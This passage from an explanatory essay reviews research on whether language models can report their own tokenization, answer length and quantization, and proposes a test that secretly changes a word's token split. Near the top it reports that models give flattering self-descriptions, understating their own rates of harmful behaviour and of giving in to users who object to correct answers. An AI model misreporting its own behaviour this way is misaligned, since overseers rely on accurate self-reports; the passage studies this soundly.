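| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and other models' self-descriptions predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer because a user objected, whatever the subject. How often it actually did so varied by subject, and the rates measured in other models predicted that variation fairly well.

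Models also described themselves flatteringly. When given only a description of the situation in a test, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, gave self-reports about as accurate as those of smaller models, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

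Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. The explanation "because of tokenization" fits this description well, since it is a theory about language models in general. Such a theory can be useful when models share a weakness. In the test of general knowledge, models mostly agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. If letter counting is similar, a model could predict many of its own miscounts from what it has read about other models.

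The study is weaker evidence about explanations of single answers. A model's tendency to give in to users shows up only over many conversations, so there may be no internal state that represents it at any one time. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why training models on their own answers can teach them to predict single responses but not broader tendencies. A miscount, by contrast, is a single response, and the tokens that led to it are in the model's input.

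It is harder to tell whether the tokens caused the miscount, because that depends on what the model would have answered if the word had been tokenized differently. The model's computation as it answers contains no record of this, so even a model with perfect access to its own states would have to infer it or rely on general knowledge.

### Models that don't notice their own compression

Izawa and colleagues studied quantization, a technical fact about models that is in some ways like the tokenizer. Companies often quantize a model to make it cheaper to run, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely, typically in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. This happens after training, so a model can't have learned from its training text that somebody quantized it.

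*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) is named after a condition in which patients don't recognize their own impairments. The researchers asked four open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether anything was wrong with them, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 8 did not meaningfully change their answers. Some models answered differently at 4 bits, but inconsistently, and the researchers attribute this to general deterioration. Showing the models text they had written did not help.

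However, a probe on the hidden states could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from just after the first compressed layer. A similar probe on the models' written answers was right less than 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. As with letter counts, a probe could extract information that the models did not report.

Training partly closed this gap. The researchers added the same small set of weights to all three versions of each model and trained them to state their precision. Their answers were correct more than 90% of the time within 600 training steps, and eventually always. But when the researchers compressed the models by a method not used in training, the 8-bit models all gave their precision as 16 bits, because they had learned to recognize only the traces of the original method.

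Models should be able to report their tokenization more easily than their compression. They train with their tokenizer from the start, and a word split into five tokens takes up five positions in the network instead of one. Compression to 8 bits also changes a model's behaviour very little, so the model may have had little reason to detect it. Still, the study shows that a model may be unable to report a technical fact even when it has a clear internal trace of it.

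### Direct questions about tokens and length

Few published studies seem to have asked models how a particular word was tokenized. The Situational Awareness Dataset includes questions about how many tokens a string contains, but a model can get close by assuming about four characters per token. *Lost in Context* (2026) includes a prompt to count the tokens in a written solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Such solutions repeat the same few phrases, so a model could estimate the count from the number of moves.

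Questions about where the token boundaries fall in a word would be more revealing, if tokenizers split that word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares several tokenizers and finds that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens. If a model confidently gave the split from another company's tokenizer, it would almost certainly have learned that split from text.

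Outsiders can only partly check Claude's answers about its own tokenization. Anthropic's token-counting service gives the number of tokens, which the company describes as an estimate, but not where the boundaries are. *Watermark Claims Under Test* used the service to find that, for two recent Claude models, "3333 pears" takes one more token than "3333pears", because the space after a number gets its own token instead of joining the next word. If a Claude model had known about the extra token before anyone published the finding, it would have been hard to explain that knowledge as something learned from its training text.

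There is a little more research on answer length. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) asked models to estimate how many tokens their answer would have before writing it. For models without instruction training, the estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length, even after several examples. Instruction-trained models did slightly better, but probes on the hidden states did far better than either. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models' estimates, because the actual length came from a separate run without the request for an estimate, and that request might have changed the answer.

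*How Much is Left?* (2026) supports the finding that models have information about length. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple probe could estimate how many tokens remained in an answer, with errors 12% to 43% smaller than those of a statistical baseline on ordinary text. When a model wrote "Wait", which often means it is about to reconsider, the probe's estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Strengthening the internal pattern that the probe reads made Llama 3.1 8B's answers to mathematics problems longer.

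None of this work involves asking a model how long its reasoning was, and *Lost in Context* tells the model to leave its reasoning out of the count. The answer to such a question would be easy to check, but a reasoning model could often find it by looking back at what it had written, which wouldn't be introspection.

### A test that changes the split secretly

No published study seems to have changed a word's tokens without changing the visible text and then asked the model to explain its miscount. This would be fairly easy with an open model. Separators like those Zhang and colleagues used would not be suitable, because they change the visible text, and that alone might change the model's explanation.

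The experimenter would ask the model how often a letter occurs in a word, once with the word split into its standard tokens and once with it split into single letters. The useful cases are those where the model gives the same wrong answer both times, because if the answers differed, the model might explain them differently without any access to its tokens. The experimenter would then ask what caused the error and how many tokens the word had, without mentioning that the split might be unusual.

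| Change | If the model repeats what it has read | If the model has access to the split |
|---|---|---|
| The word arrives in single letters | It still says that it received chunks of the word | It says that it received separate letters |
| The word arrives in unusual pieces | It gives the standard split, or another model's | It gives the unusual pieces |
| The model is converted to byte level | It still says that it reads tokens | It describes smaller units |

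Reporting the split correctly would not show that the model can explain its errors. To test that, the experimenter could take the words that the model got wrong in the standard split and separate the errors that disappear when the words are split into single letters from those that remain. A model with some insight into its errors should attribute the ones that disappear to tokenization more often than the ones that remain. Another model should read the same conversations and guess the causes, to show how much can be inferred from the words alone. It would also be useful to include lists of apples that the model miscounted, since hidden letters can't explain those errors.

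Bolmo, a byte-level version of Olmo 3, started with most of the original model's weights, so it probably also inherited what Olmo 3 had learned to say about itself. If Bolmo said that it couldn't see individual letters, that would be strong evidence that it was repeating something it had learned to say. If it said that it saw text in chunks, the evidence would be weaker, because it still groups bytes. The additional training might also have changed how Bolmo talks about itself, so its answers should be compared with those of the Olmo 3 that had the same training but kept its tokens.

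A model that has not been trained to report its split would probably do badly. Llama 3.1 could barely distinguish an unusual split from a misspelling, and the compressed models did not report a difference that a probe could find easily. Such training might help, but the test would then need kinds of split that were not in the training. Otherwise the model might only have learned to output "single letters" whenever that one pattern appeared, as the compressed models learned to recognize one method of compression.
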